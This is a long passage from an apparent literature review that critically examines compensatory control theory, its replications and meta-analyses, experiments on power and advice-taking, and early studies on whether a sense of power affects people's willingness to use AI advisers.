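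The first experiment took place a week before a regional election in Andalusia. The 146 participants read that experts thought people either could or could not control the course of the economic crisis, and then listed two effects of the crisis that people could or could not control, to match what they had read. A third group read about sports. Average support for the conservative People's Party, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 10.0 in the low-control group, 15.7 in the sports group and 22.8 in the high-control group. The low-control group also endorsed the Spanish political system less than the high-control group (2.93 against 3.31 on a 7-point scale, d = 0.52), although compensatory control theory predicts that people who feel less control will support the system more.

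Low trust might explain part of the discrepancy. Many Spaniards were dissatisfied with their government, and in the 2008 experiment only people who trusted the government defended the status quo more strongly. But distrust should have removed the effect, not reversed it. The texts may explain the reversal. Reading that nobody could control the crisis may have made the People's Party, which governed nationally, look useless, while reading that people could control it may have made the party look competent. On support for the political system, the sports group scored about midway between the other two groups and didn't differ significantly from either, so it is unclear which text had the effect.

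A more basic problem is that the texts did not change how much control participants felt over their own lives. The same was true in the second experiment, which used a similar procedure with 88 people in university libraries before the 2016 general election. Low perceived control may therefore not have caused the drop in support. In the first experiment, people who felt less control over their lives also supported the People's Party less (r = .26). This is arguably more relevant evidence, but the correlation is modest and doesn't show that feeling less control caused the lower support.

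The third experiment produced a different result. By October 2016 Spain had been without a new government for more than seven months, and the People's Party was the only one in a position to end the deadlock. Participants described something in their lives that they could or could not control. They then read about Spain's war with France in the early nineteenth century, in a version that stressed either the Spaniards' failure to prevent the coronation of a French king or their success in deposing him. Average support for the People's Party was as follows:

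| Version of the war | Low personal control | High personal control |
|---|---|---|
| Spaniards failed to stop the French king | 28.9 | 20.4 |
| Spaniards deposed him | 19.4 | 24.6 |

After reading about the failure, people in the low-control condition supported the governing party more. Rodríguez-López and colleagues conclude that people back whichever option seems able to get something done, which in a deadlock was the governing party.

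The evidence for this appealing explanation is thin. The difference of 8.5 points in the first row is small next to a standard deviation of about 29, and a statistical test across all the parties found no significant effect. This time the manipulation check did show a huge difference, 1.5 against 8.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, but participants were rating how much the situation they had just described made them feel in control. People told to describe something uncontrollable will naturally give a low rating, whatever they feel about the rest of their lives.

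The researchers then chose a setting in which change was clearly possible: France in 2017, just after both traditional parties had failed to reach the second round of the presidential election. Among 75 French voters, low control again reduced support for the Republicans, the traditional conservative party. The fifth experiment used a hypothetical Spanish election and found a similar drop.

People who reject an old party do not necessarily support a new one. Low control did not significantly increase support for either of the new parties in the first experiment, and it did not make people keener to reform the electoral system in the second. This matters for AI because chatbots are a new alternative to doctors, lawyers and housing officers. People who feel powerless might lose patience with established experts without turning to a chatbot instead.

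Other research from the same period of economic threat links a sense of low control to support for authority. *Dangerous Worldview and Perceived Sociopolitical Control* reports that people who thought citizens had little influence over politics were more authoritarian and, as a result, trusted an authoritarian leader more. These beliefs concern citizens in general, not a person's control over their own life. Still, a leader who promises to take charge and a party that can end a deadlock both seem able to act, even if one threatens the existing order and the other represents it. Low control may lead people to favor agents with that apparent ability, rather than authority as such.

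If so, people who feel powerless should prefer a chatbot that can file an appeal or book a viewing to one that only gives advice. That would contrast with Park and colleagues' observation that people are generally reluctant to let AI act for them. It would also mean that these users care less about whether an AI system seems authoritative than about evidence that it gets results.

People may also see themselves as the agent able to act. Goode, Keefer and Molina, in *A Compensatory Control Account of Meritocracy*, found that threatening US citizens' sense of control increased their faith that hard work guarantees success. This belief about the economic system may be mistaken, but it makes success depend on the individual's own effort. A person who responded this way to losing her flat might use a chatbot to write twice as many rental applications without ever asking it which flat to take.

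## Replications and pooled evidence

The 2008 experiment on belief in a controlling God had about nine people per group. Hoogeveen and colleagues repeated it with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States and found no effect. However, recalling an uncontrollable event did not make their participants feel noticeably less in control of their lives, so the result is stronger evidence that the recall task failed than that the theory is wrong.

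### The registered replication

The researchers set their hypotheses and planned their analyses before collecting any data, and reviewers approved the plan. Aaron Kay, the first author of the 2008 paper, was on the team and agreed to the plan in advance. His involvement makes it harder to argue that the replication failed because outsiders misunderstood the original.

The 438 Dutch and 391 American participants did the original recall task and answered the original two questions about a controlling God. The researchers left out the questions about God as a creator. They added some about how much control participants felt over their lives, placing these after the questions about God so that they could not influence those answers. Average belief in a controlling God, from 1 to 7, was as follows:

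| Country | Recalled total control | Recalled no control | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2.76 | 2.55 | 5.41 |
| United States | 3.20 | 3.37 | 11.16 |

The American difference was in the predicted direction but was only about 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.77 for the original effect, as reported by Hoogeveen and colleagues. In the Netherlands, people who had recalled an uncontrollable event believed slightly less in a controlling God than the other participants.

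The questions about God seem to have measured belief well. Women believed more strongly than men in both countries, as surveys usually find, and belief closely tracked how religious people said they were. The effect might still have existed only among religious people, since atheists would not turn to God. The American data counted against this possibility by a factor of about 10, while the Dutch data barely favored either answer.

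### What the failed manipulation check implies

The procedure failed its manipulation check, which tests whether it changed the feeling it was meant to change. Ratings of general control over life differed between the two groups by 0.008 standard deviations in the Netherlands and 0.081 in the United States, with Bayes factors of 8.79 and 4.06, respectively, in favor of no difference.

Participants had followed the instructions. Americans who described an uncontrollable event rated their control over it at 2.32, compared with 5.89 for those who described a controllable one. But one American's uncontrollable event was a neighbor quietly paying for dinner. That is very different from losing a job and a flat, and a person can remember it accurately without feeling less in control of her life.

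The replication leaves open what a real loss of control would do to people's beliefs, because recalling a pleasant surprise didn't lower participants' perceived control. But this also weakens the original finding. If the recall task doesn't lower perceived control, then lowered control can't explain why belief in God rose in the 2008 study.

In a separate pilot study, Kay and colleagues found that the recall task lowered general feelings of control. They left this check out of the main experiment because they expected belief in God to restore those feelings before they could measure the drop. Hoogeveen and colleagues point out that this can't explain why they found no drop in perceived control, because belief in God did not rise in their study and so had not restored it.

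Participants could have restored their sense of control another way, such as by insisting that they run their own lives. Rodríguez-López and colleagues mention such denial when discussing why their texts about the economic crisis did not lower general personal control. But in two later studies, people who recalled an unpleasant loss of control reported less control over their lives, which suggests that denial is not the usual response.

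### Why the recall task may have failed

Hoogeveen and colleagues suspect that good memories are not threatening, and that recalling any event at a computer may be too weak an experience to change how people see their lives. They doubt that the task was simply too difficult. Excluding the 70 participants who could not think of a suitable event did not change the result.

Earlier evidence supports the suspicion about good memories. In two experiments in *Lacking Control*, participants who lacked control in bad circumstances were more likely to see patterns that weren't there. Those who lacked control in good circumstances saw fewer images than people with full control.

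Bukowski, Potoczek and colleagues (2024), in *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?*, compared three versions of the recall task in a preregistered experiment with 506 people in Poland. All three produced the expected difference in how much control people remembered having over the event. Their effects on how people felt afterward were less consistent:

| Event to recall | General perceived control in the low-control group | Other differences from the high-control group |
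|---|---|---|
| A positive event, as in 2008 | Not significantly lower | None in emotion or fatigue |
| Any event | Lower | More negative emotion, less positive emotion, more fatigue |
| A negative event | Lower | More negative emotion, clearer memories |

The recall task lowers perceived control only in the versions that also change people's mood, not in the version that keeps mood constant. This is a serious problem for using the task to study AI advice. If participants followed a chatbot more closely after recalling an uncontrollable event, it might be because they felt powerless or because they were too tired and unhappy to question it.

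Even the drop in perceived control after the negative task is hard to interpret. Participants in the low-control group also had to give three arguments that the future is uncontrollable, while the high-control group gave three arguments that they controlled their own future. People who have just argued that they are in control will naturally say so on a questionnaire.

The free version has a different weakness, which is that some participants in the low-control group spent the task remembering how they coped. Bukowski and colleagues also analyzed 627 students' memories from earlier studies that used this version. In the low-control group, 34% described actively trying to influence the situation, and 21% of the stories had a happy ending.

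Bukowski and colleagues suggest that recalling a lucky event makes the world seem random but doesn't make people feel ineffective. If so, the questions about control over life measured the wrong feeling, and the replication's failed check matters less. The replication still wouldn't support the original finding, because belief in God did not rise. According to the theory, a sense that events are random should make a controlling God more appealing.

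### A correlation in the United States but not the Netherlands

Hoogeveen and colleagues had also planned to test whether people's general sense of control was related to their belief in a controlling God, whichever event they had recalled. Americans who felt less control over their lives tended to believe more in a controlling God (Kendall's tau = −0.144, with a Bayes factor of 1,185 in favor of a link). In the Netherlands, tau was −0.010, with a Bayes factor of about 12 against a link.

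Tau is based on comparisons between pairs of people. Leaving ties aside, a value of −0.144 means that the person who felt less in control believed more in a controlling God in about 57% of American pairs, and less in the other 43%. The link is therefore weak, although the evidence that it exists is very strong.

The theory can explain the difference between the countries, since Americans are more religious and the Dutch have a stronger welfare state. Van Elk, who co-authored the replication, later concluded that religion can provide a sense of control only where being religious is the social norm. By analogy, feeling powerless might lead people to rely on AI only where consulting it is already normal.

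But the correlation does not show that low control strengthens belief. Hoogeveen and colleagues note that believing God controls events implies that people control less themselves. Illness or poverty could also cause both the belief and the sense of low control. A survey linking low perceived control to reliance on AI would have the same problem, because people who let a chatbot make their decisions may come to feel less in control.

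The correlation also suggests how small an effect the experiment should have produced. A tau of −0.144 corresponds roughly to an ordinary correlation of −.22. Suppose that all of this reflects an effect of perceived control on belief. The recall task changed Americans' perceived control by at most about 0.08 standard deviations, so it should have changed their belief by

0.22 × 0.081 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations

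The replication is good evidence against an effect as large as the one in the original experiment, but it could not have detected the weak effect that would be consistent with the survey answers. Detecting an effect that small would take tens of thousands of people per group.

Kay still supports the theory. He and his coauthors concluded that recall tasks may be ineffective, and that lasting differences in perceived control still fit the theory, at least in the United States. He presented the theory again in 2023 with Gibbs and colleagues. This position is consistent with the data, but it leaves the theory without much of the experimental support that made it persuasive.

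### Pooled estimates and publication bias

Belief in God is only one of the outcomes that researchers have studied. In *Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world*, Landau, Kay and Whitson pooled 55 studies of how control threats affect people's preference for order in general. The average effect was r = .24. For two groups of equal size, the following formula converts r to d:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.48 / √(1 − 0.0576) ≈ 0.49

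This is a medium-sized effect. The original analysis showed no sign of publication bias, which arises when journals favor studies that find an effect and researchers leave other studies unpublished.

Van Elk and Lodder (2018), in *Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, reanalyzed the same studies and found strong evidence of bias. Hoogeveen and colleagues explain that the meta-analysis had hidden this bias by overstating the studies' standard errors, which measure how imprecise each result is. A coding error may have caused the overstatement.

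Analysts look for publication bias by plotting each study's effect against its precision. Small studies are imprecise, so their results should scatter widely on both sides of the average. If small studies with weak or negative results are missing, the plot is lopsided. Incorrect standard errors misplace studies on the plot and can make a lopsided plot look balanced. Correcting the standard errors raised the average slightly to r = .26, but adjusting for the missing studies lowered it to .186, or a d of about 0.38.

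The original experiment on God shows why small studies inflate the average. In a simple comparison of two groups of nine people, a difference must be about one standard deviation to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.38 standard deviations, a significant result must be at least two and a half times the true effect. Hoogeveen and colleagues calculate that an experiment of that size would have had only a 12% chance of detecting such an effect. For their own study they estimated that they needed 185 people per group, and they aimed for 200.

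They also pooled the earlier experiments that had measured belief in a controlling God after a control threat. The combined estimate was d = 0.60, with a plausible range from 0.25 to 0.96, but most of the individual studies provided only weak evidence, and all but the last two had fewer than 50 participants. The only compelling result came from a 2016 conference poster. Its graph appeared to show an average of about 7.8 in the low-control group on a scale that ended at 7, and its authors did not reply to a request for the figures. Alper and Sümer's study found moderate evidence against the effect. Pooling could not make up for the poor quality of the studies, and a single large experiment did not reproduce the estimate of 0.60.

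The corrected estimate of 0.38 covers many outcomes besides belief in God, and some of them may respond to control threats even if belief in God does not. But any correction for missing studies is a guess based on the published ones. New experiments are a better test, and van Elk and Lodder ran seven.

Whitson and Galinsky (2008) reported in *Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception* that people lacking control saw images in visual noise, found false correlations in stock market information and perceived conspiracies. Van Elk and Lodder followed up with experiments measuring magical thinking (three experiments), the tendency to detect other beings that aren't there (two), conspiracy beliefs (one) and paranormal beliefs (one). Overall, they found no effect of control threats on any of these outcomes, and their Bayesian analyses favored no effect.

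Besides asking for memories, the experiments used unsolvable anagrams in the test of belief in precognition, according to Bukowski and colleagues. With these, people experience failure directly, whatever they try. Failing at a word puzzle need not affect how much control people feel over life as a whole, even if it might seem a stronger threat than remembering a free dinner. In four of the seven experiments, people's general feelings of control were nevertheless related to the outcomes, as in the American sample.

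Most of these experiments also differed from the originals in either the threat or the outcome. Of the attempts that Bukowski and colleagues list, only the one by Hoogeveen and colleagues repeated the original procedure directly. The others may have failed because of those changes, but a theory that applies to governments, gods and possibly chatbots should not depend on the exact wording of a memory task.

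### Belief in conspiracies

Gibbs and colleagues use research on conspiracy beliefs to argue that an external agent need not be benevolent to restore a sense of order. This evidence has also become weaker. Stojanov and Halberstadt's (2020) meta-analysis, *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?*, pooled 45 effects from 23 published and unpublished studies and found an average effect of d = −0.05, not significantly different from zero. The effect did not differ between students and people recruited online.

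Six of the experiments are especially useful because they address the problem of the failed check. Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*, recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first experiment, 272 people recalled an event that they could not control, an event that they could, or the previous night's dinner. They then rated their mastery over their lives from 1 to 4 and their general tendency to believe in conspiracies from 1 to 7:

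| Event recalled | Mastery over life | Conspiracy belief |
|---|---|---|
| One they could not control | 2.64 | 3.66 |
| One they could control | 2.89 | 3.84 |
| Last night's dinner | 2.96 | 3.99 |

This time, people who recalled an uncontrollable event did feel less mastery than those who recalled dinner, by about 0.58 standard deviations. But they believed in conspiracies slightly less, though the difference was not significant. A failure to lower people's sense of mastery therefore can't explain why belief in conspiracies didn't rise.

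In the third experiment, Stojanov and colleagues removed the check in case it had prevented an effect by giving people a chance to reassert that they were in control. They still found no significant difference. In the fourth, they replaced the general questions with 15 specific conspiracy theories and again found no effect.

The fifth experiment tested whether people want an agent who is in control. The researchers paired conspiracy theories that were about equally believable and typical but differed in whether the conspirators' goal was control. One pair consisted of the claim that there is a secret alien base in Antarctica and the claim that the Soviet Union only pretended to collapse. If people who lack control look for someone in charge, a control threat should make theories about conspirators seeking control, like the Soviet one, more appealing, but it did not.

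In the last experiment, 501 people recalled either an uncontrollable event or something neutral, then read about either the US government's competent response to Hurricane Irma or its botched response to Hurricane Katrina. Low control should have increased conspiracy beliefs mostly when the government looked incompetent and could not serve as a source of order. The researchers found no significant evidence of this, which also counts against the idea that external agents substitute for one another.

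The pooled effect across five of the experiments was d = −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.13. The interval excludes the effect of about 0.38 that the corrected meta-analysis would suggest, but the evidence against a small effect is weaker. In the first experiment, mastery correlated with conspiracy belief at r = −.237. If that correlation were entirely causal, a 0.58 standard deviation drop in mastery would increase conspiracy belief by about 0.14, just outside the interval.

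One positive result suggests that the comparison group matters. Van Prooijen and Acker (2015), in *The influence of control on belief in conspiracy theories*, found that making people feel in control reduced conspiracy beliefs compared with a neutral group. However, Stojanov and colleagues estimate that this study had only a 22% chance of detecting an effect of typical size for psychology. In their own first experiment, recalling a controllable event did not raise perceived control above the neutral level.

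The evidence on conspiracies may not fully apply to chatbots. Stojanov and colleagues argue that conspirators are a poor source of comfort because they are hostile, and that people can lose social standing by believing in them. A chatbot is friendly, and many people use one without embarrassment. Low control could therefore make AI more appealing even if it doesn't make conspiracy theories more appealing, but that would be a new finding, and this literature offers little support for it.

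### Government support and real losses of control

The 2008 experiment in which low control made people defend their political system has had less scrutiny. FORRT's replication atlas records only one replication of the paper by Kay and colleagues, which repeated the study of belief in God. The Spanish and French experiments by Rodríguez-López and colleagues are related, but they tested a rival theory and mostly found less support for traditional parties. The researchers acknowledge that they did not preregister the experiments and that most samples were small. The effect on government support is therefore neither confirmed nor refuted. This is unfortunate because a government that people can consult and complain to resembles an AI adviser more closely than God does.

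Recent tests have also failed to support the rival theory. In *Norm vigilance in reaction to control threat*, Czepluch, Jugert and Fritsche (2026) reported five studies that failed to show that people who lack control pay closer attention to their own group's norms, or distort them. In the first, 117 people on a German campus described two aspects of their lives that made them feel either helpless or effective. They then read which behaviors students in Germany, Poland and the Czech Republic supposedly found acceptable. Later they recalled the German norms almost equally well in both conditions, with 5.41 and 5.43 correct answers out of 6. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room for improvement, so the test could easily have missed an effect.

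The manipulation check in that study showed a large difference (d = 1.13), but its questions covered only what participants had just described, as in the third Spanish experiment. A study of AI advice could pass the same kind of check without making anyone feel powerless.

Real events can lower perceived control far more than a writing task. Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2022), in *Perceived Lack of Control and Conspiracy Theory Beliefs*, found that people on the losing side of a political referendum became more inclined to believe in conspiracies. Tornado victims came to believe more in weather conspiracies, and changes in perceived control predicted changes in those beliefs. These results fit the theory better than most laboratory experiments. But a tornado also gives its victims new reasons to wonder about the weather, and losing a referendum gives people a grievance against the winners.

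## Experiments on power and advice from people

Studies of power and advice measure whether people replace their own judgment with someone else's, which the research on God and government does not. They are therefore better evidence about deference, although their advisors are people, not AI systems, and they examine the sense of power rather than perceived control.

### Power, confidence and advice

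*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) proposed that power makes people surer of their own judgment and therefore less willing to revise it. The first study surveyed 208 people about to start a business degree, most of them still working full-time. Participants rated their power at work, such as their authority over hiring and pay. About four coworkers per participant rated how much that person took colleagues' opinions into account.

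People with more power got slightly lower ratings, but the simple correlation (−.09) was not statistically significant. It became significant after the researchers adjusted for gender, time spent working together and whether coworkers considered the person a good leader. The last adjustment is reasonable, since people tend to rate colleagues they admire highly on every trait, but a result that depends on it is weak evidence.

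The second study measured behavior. Sixty-three undergraduates estimated the tuition fees of seven US universities, saw what another student had supposedly guessed and gave final estimates. The weight of advice averaged 0.45, and it was lower among students with a greater sense of power (r = −.33).

The other two studies were experiments. In one, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars, then described an event in which they had power, an event in which they lacked it, or their meals over the past three days. They rated their confidence in their estimates, saw another person's estimates, and revised their own. Because the recall task came after the first estimates, it could affect participants' confidence in them but not their accuracy. The other experiment used the tuition task with 126 students and had no neutral group.

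| Event recalled | Weight of advice (coins) | Confidence (coins) | Weight of advice (tuition) | Confidence (tuition) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacking power | 0.277 | 3.90 | 0.247 | 3.18 |
| Meals | 0.264 | 3.96 | – | – |
| Having power | 0.188 | 4.32 | 0.187 | 3.78 |

If confidence explains the effect of power, the effect should shrink when the analysis holds confidence constant. It shrank by about half in both tuition studies, but only by about an eighth in the coin experiment. The researchers measured confidence but did not manipulate it, so something else may have affected both confidence and advice-taking. The high-power and low-power groups did not differ significantly in their opinions of the advisor, which suggests that power changed participants' view of themselves.

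"Low confidence" is a slightly misleading name for this explanation, though, because the low-power students in the tuition experiment were still overconfident, just less so than the high-power students. Students guessed how many of their seven first estimates were within $2,000 of the truth. Those who had recalled having power guessed 2.63 too many on average, and those who had recalled lacking it guessed 1.80 too many.

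### When powerful people listen

In *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012) had 132 students estimate the money in jars of coins, recall having or lacking power, and then revise their estimates with advice. The researchers told half of the students that the advisor had practiced the task ten times with feedback. The average weight of advice was 0.63 in the low-power group and 0.14 in the high-power group. High-power students ignored the practiced advisor on 75.5% of their judgments and the unpracticed one on 67.7%. Low-power students ignored the practiced advisor on 9.4% of their judgments and the unpracticed one on 23.3%.

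In another experiment, with 199 students, the advisor had supposedly been either average or among the top 5% in an earlier session. Low-power students again gave the better advisor more weight, while high-power students made no distinction. Tost and colleagues attribute this to experts threatening a powerful person's standing. When the advisor was an expert, high-power students did report feeling more competitive than low-power students (5.70 against 4.32 on a 7-point scale). But students answered this question after giving their final estimates, so rejecting the expert's advice may have made them feel more competitive.

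The last experiment is more convincing because it manipulated competition. All 202 participants recalled having power, then learned that they would either cooperate or compete with their advisor in a later task. Those who expected to compete ignored expert advice on 38.7% of judgments, compared with 15.1% for those who expected to cooperate. If powerful people reject advice partly out of rivalry, they may be more willing to take it from an AI system, which few users would see as a rival for status.

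How open powerful people are to advice also depends on how they see their power. De Wit, Scheepers and colleagues (2017), in *Whether Power Holders Construe Their Power as Responsibility or Opportunity*, surveyed 49 supervisors and their subordinates. Subordinates described supervisors with a greater sense of power as less open to advice only if the supervisors saw their power mainly as an opportunity to do what they wanted, rather than as a responsibility.

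In two experiments, people gave advice more weight when they thought of power as a responsibility than when they thought of it as an opportunity. In the first, 199 people in powerful jobs in Chile and the Netherlands estimated prices and later saw an expert's figures. Those who had recalled a time when power felt like a responsibility gave the expert's figures more weight than those who had recalled the opportunities it gave them (d = 0.43). The second experiment made 75 students captains of two-person teams and described the role as a responsibility, as an opportunity, or neutrally. The difference between the responsibility and opportunity groups was larger (d = 0.66). Pooling these two experiments with a third study gives d = 0.45.

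Confidence did not explain these results, because it was about the same however participants thought of their power. In the team experiment, captains who thought of their role as a responsibility rated the advice as more valuable. Self-doubt is therefore not the only reason people take more advice. But the captains rated the advice after using it, and may have praised it to justify having followed it.

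Someone can have little power and a great deal of responsibility. If the woman who lost her flat had two children to house, she might welcome advice because so much depended on her decision, rather than because she felt powerless. De Wit and colleagues' survey doesn't support this explanation, because supervisors who felt little power took about as much advice regardless of how they saw their role. But the survey included only 49 supervisors, so it could easily have missed a difference.

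### Do powerless people take more advice, or powerful people less?

A difference between high-power and low-power groups doesn't show which group is behaving unusually. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, reviewed 399 studies of power and found that 64% compared only these two groups. Another 17% added a neutral group. The remaining 74 studies compared either a high-power or a low-power group with a neutral group, and only three of those examined low power. Researchers who compared only high and low power nevertheless attributed the difference to high power more than half the time.

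The coin experiment by See and colleagues had a neutral group, and the low-power group behaved almost exactly like it. The gap between the neutral and high-power groups was about 85% of the gap between the low-power and high-power groups. See and colleagues concluded that the groups differed because powerful people took less advice, not because powerless people took more. The result does not rule out a small effect of low power, since the published test statistics imply that recalling a lack of power could have changed the weight of advice by between about −0.05 and +0.07.

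Tost and colleagues found something different when 107 students estimated the weight of people in photographs, with a dollar for each estimate within ten pounds of the truth. The neutral group described a trip to the supermarket. Low-power students took significantly more advice than this group, and high-power students took significantly less:

| Event recalled | Judgments on which students ignored the advice | Judgments on which they adopted it completely |
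|---|---|---|
| Lacking power | 25.7% | 37.8% |
| Supermarket trip | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Having power | 65.6% | 3.0% |

The low-power and neutral groups ignored the advice at fairly similar rates. They differed mainly in how often they gave up their own estimate altogether, which is much closer to deference than moving partway toward the advice. Of all the results with human advisors, this one best supports the idea that powerlessness makes people defer.

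It is hard to know how much to trust this result, because the groups had only about 36 people each, compared with about 85 in See and colleagues' coin experiment. The effects in this set of experiments are also surprisingly large. In the experiment with practiced and unpracticed advisors, the low-power and high-power groups differed by about 1.4 standard deviations, roughly three times the difference See and colleagues found with a similar recall task and similar jars of coins.

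Another reason to want an independent replication is that in 2023 the research blog Data Colada reported evidence of data tampering in four other papers that Francesca Gino co-authored, which journals have since retracted. Gino maintains that she never fabricated data, according to Freakonomics Radio's *Why Is There So Much Fraud in Academia?*. Data Colada's posts did not concern the power experiments and are not evidence against them. But the case that powerless people take more advice than a neutral group rests largely on this one small experiment, and See and colleagues' larger one suggests the opposite.

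Low power also can't be assumed to have the opposite effects of high power. Schaerer and colleagues ran two experiments in which low-power participants took less action than high-power participants but were just as inclined to treat other people as objects. The difference in action matters for advice outside the laboratory, because paying a deposit or appealing an eviction takes initiative that changing a number on a screen does not. *From low power to action* (He, Schaerer and colleagues, 2025) describes employees who lack power as the least likely to act to pursue their goals. Such people might accept a plan more readily and still not carry it out.

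### What the recall task changes

Most of these experiments relied on recall tasks, which worked poorly in the research on perceived control. In See and colleagues' two experiments, the high-power and low-power groups differed by about two and four standard deviations on the manipulation checks, but participants were again rating the event they had described, not how they felt in general.

Asking people how they feel now gives a much smaller difference, only 0.34 standard deviations in the German studies of the sense-of-power questionnaire. In See and colleagues' correlational study, a sense of power one standard deviation higher went with a weight of advice about 0.33 standard deviations lower. If that link were entirely causal, the recall task should change the weight of advice by

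0.34 × 0.33 ≈ 0.11 standard deviations

The actual difference in their coin experiment was about 0.45, four times as large. The comparison is rough, because these figures come from different groups of people and a lasting sense of power may not work like a momentary one. Still, it suggests that the recall task does something besides changing how powerful people feel, or that the experiments overestimate its effect on advice-taking.

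Mood is one possible explanation. Remembering a boss who blocked a promotion is unpleasant, and the recall tasks that lowered perceived control also worsened people's mood. See and colleagues found that mood did not explain the link between power and advice, but they tested this only in the correlational study, which had no recall task.

The instructions also mix power with control. See and colleagues defined lacking power as lacking influence "over others or a situation", being evaluated, or lacking control over a resource, so a participant could have described a cancelled flight. The low-power condition may therefore have lowered some people's sense of control as well as their sense of power, and the results don't show which feeling affected their use of advice.

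Giving people actual power avoids some of these problems. De Wit and colleagues' team captains could decide the final answers and how to divide a €25 bonus, and they reported feeling powerful in that role. An equivalent experiment on low power would have to let another person make such decisions for some participants, and then give those participants a separate task with advice.

### When taking more advice improves accuracy

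People usually give advice too little weight, so someone who listens more because she feels powerless may end up more accurate. Suppose that the person and the advisor are equally good and their errors are unrelated. If she gives the advice a weight of w, her typical error falls to this fraction of what it was:

remaining error = √((1 − w)² + w²)

| Weight of advice | Remaining error |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignoring the advice) | 100% |
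| 0.19 (high power, coin experiment) | 83% |
| 0.28 (low power, coin experiment) | 77% |
| 0.5 (averaging) | 71% |
| 1 (copying the advice) | 100% |

Both groups would benefit from the advice, and the low-power group would benefit more, even though it would still use too little of it. But if the advisor's typical error were twice the person's own, the best weight on the advice would be 0.2, and the high-power group's weight would be almost exactly right.

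See and colleagues' tuition experiment tested accuracy using real advice from students who had done the task before. The low-power group's final estimates were off by $8,748 on average, and the high-power group's by $10,015. The paper's abstract describes the high-power participants as less accurate, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .086). The low-power group's error was $498 larger than it would have been if they had always averaged, and the high-power group's was $1,542 larger, a significant difference (p = .013).

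By contrast, the students in the photograph experiment who copied the advice relied on it too much, given what they knew. They knew only that it came from a randomly chosen earlier participant, who was presumably about as good at the task as they were. Copying such a person is no more accurate on average than ignoring them. It didn't hurt these students' accuracy because the researchers had supplied estimates within 5% of the true weight.

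None of these experiments tested whether powerless people follow advice that is clearly wrong. In most of them, the advice was correct or nearly correct, so people benefited from deferring. Low-power students distinguished between better and worse advisors when the researchers told them which was which. Chatbot users are rarely told how good their advisor is and have to judge the quality of an answer from the answer itself.

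## Experiments on control, power and AI advice

A direct test of whether powerlessness makes people defer to AI would lower some participants' perceived control, check that it had dropped, and then measure how far all participants followed an AI's advice, including wrong advice. A limited search found no such experiment, even one without the wrong advice, but it could have missed one. The closest experiments change people's sense of power and then ask how willing they would be to use an AI system, without giving them any advice from it. In these experiments, people who feel powerful are usually more willing to use the AI.

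Other experiments differ in where the powerlessness comes from. In some, the AI system takes a decision out of the user's hands. In others, people read about an unfair society or think about God, and then choose between an AI system and a human. The source matters because somebody who feels powerless because of an AI system can regain control by refusing to use it, but refusing doesn't restore control to somebody who feels powerless for another reason, such as losing a flat.

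### Sense of power and willingness to use AI

*Feeling powerful and less emotional* (Ren and Hu, 2026) reports three experiments with people recruited online in China. In the first, 229 participants imagined being either the owner of a company or an employee and wrote about what they would be like in that role. They then imagined needing a skin cancer screening and rated their preference from 1 (an AI doctor) to 8 (a human doctor). Those in the employee role averaged 5.89 and those in the owner role 4.89 (d = 0.43), so the owner group was more open to the AI doctor.

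The third experiment used the same writing task with 365 people, who then rated from 1 to 9 how acceptable they would find an AI dating consultant or an AI financial adviser:

| Service | Imagined being an employee | Imagined being the boss |
|---|---|---|
| Dating | 5.11 | 6.01 |
| Finance | 6.02 | 6.06 |

Ren and Hu propose that AI makes people uneasy and that powerful people give less weight to such feelings. Choosing investments involves little feeling, so power should make no difference there. The averages fit this explanation, but the researchers inferred the role of feelings from the type of service instead of measuring it, and the difference between the two services was only just significant (p = .043).

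Neither of the first two experiments had a neutral group. The third did, but it had no low-power group. Its 600 participants read about a screening by an AI doctor or by a human, Dr. Zhang. Half of the texts addressed the reader with the polite Chinese word for "you", which signals respect for someone of higher standing, and half used the informal word. The polite version raised ratings of the AI doctor from 6.13 to 6.59 out of 9 but made no difference to ratings of Dr. Zhang. At most, the three experiments show that feeling more powerful than usual makes people more open to AI, not that feeling less powerful than usual makes them less open to it.

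Power may not even explain the effect of the polite wording. Participants who read the polite version felt only about 0.16 standard deviations more powerful than the others, which was not quite significant, yet they rated the AI doctor about 0.28 standard deviations higher. If the ratings had depended only on sense of power, they should have risen by only about 0.16. The gap could be due to chance, but people may also just like a polite machine. Dr. Zhang already scored about 7.5, so politeness had less room to raise that rating.

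Ren and Hu acknowledge a different weakness in the writing task, which is that bosses and employees differ in more than power. A boss is also richer, for example, and used to handing work to others. The manipulation check has the same flaw as those in the recall experiments, because participants rated how they had felt while imagining the role.

The first experiment also made participants choose between two experts, a human doctor and an AI system. Someone who feels powerless and wants an authority to take charge might well pick the doctor. The result suggests that people who feel powerless prefer a doctor to an AI system when both are available, but it doesn't show that they would rather rely on themselves. Their choice also differs from that of the woman with the chatbot, who had no housing lawyer to choose instead.

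Li and Ali (2026), in *The Impact of Sense of Power on Consumer Click-Through Intention*, found a similar effect for personalized shopping recommendations. In their scenarios, people who felt more powerful were more inclined to click on what an AI recommended, apparently because they felt more capable. The effect was much weaker when they worried about privacy. This explanation differs from Ren and Hu's and fits the idea that AI is a tool for people who feel able to use it. However, clicking on a recommendation is not the same as deferring to it, since a shopper may click on several and buy nothing.

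In *Resistance or compliance?* (2025), 68 students browsed short posts after hearing either that an algorithm had chosen the posts to suit their habits or that the order was random. The order was random for everyone. Students who believed an algorithm had chosen their posts scored higher on a compliance scale, but the scale measured whether they liked the posts and wanted to see more, which is closer to enjoyment. These students also felt slightly more powerful (p = .06). This accounted for 18% of the effect on compliance scores when they were looking for a film to show at a class meeting, but no significant share when they were browsing idly. Because students rated their sense of power after browsing, enjoying the posts may have made them feel powerful rather than the other way round. The published averages are also inconsistent, because the algorithm group's overall compliance score (5.36)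 is lower than its score on either task (5.44 and 5.83).

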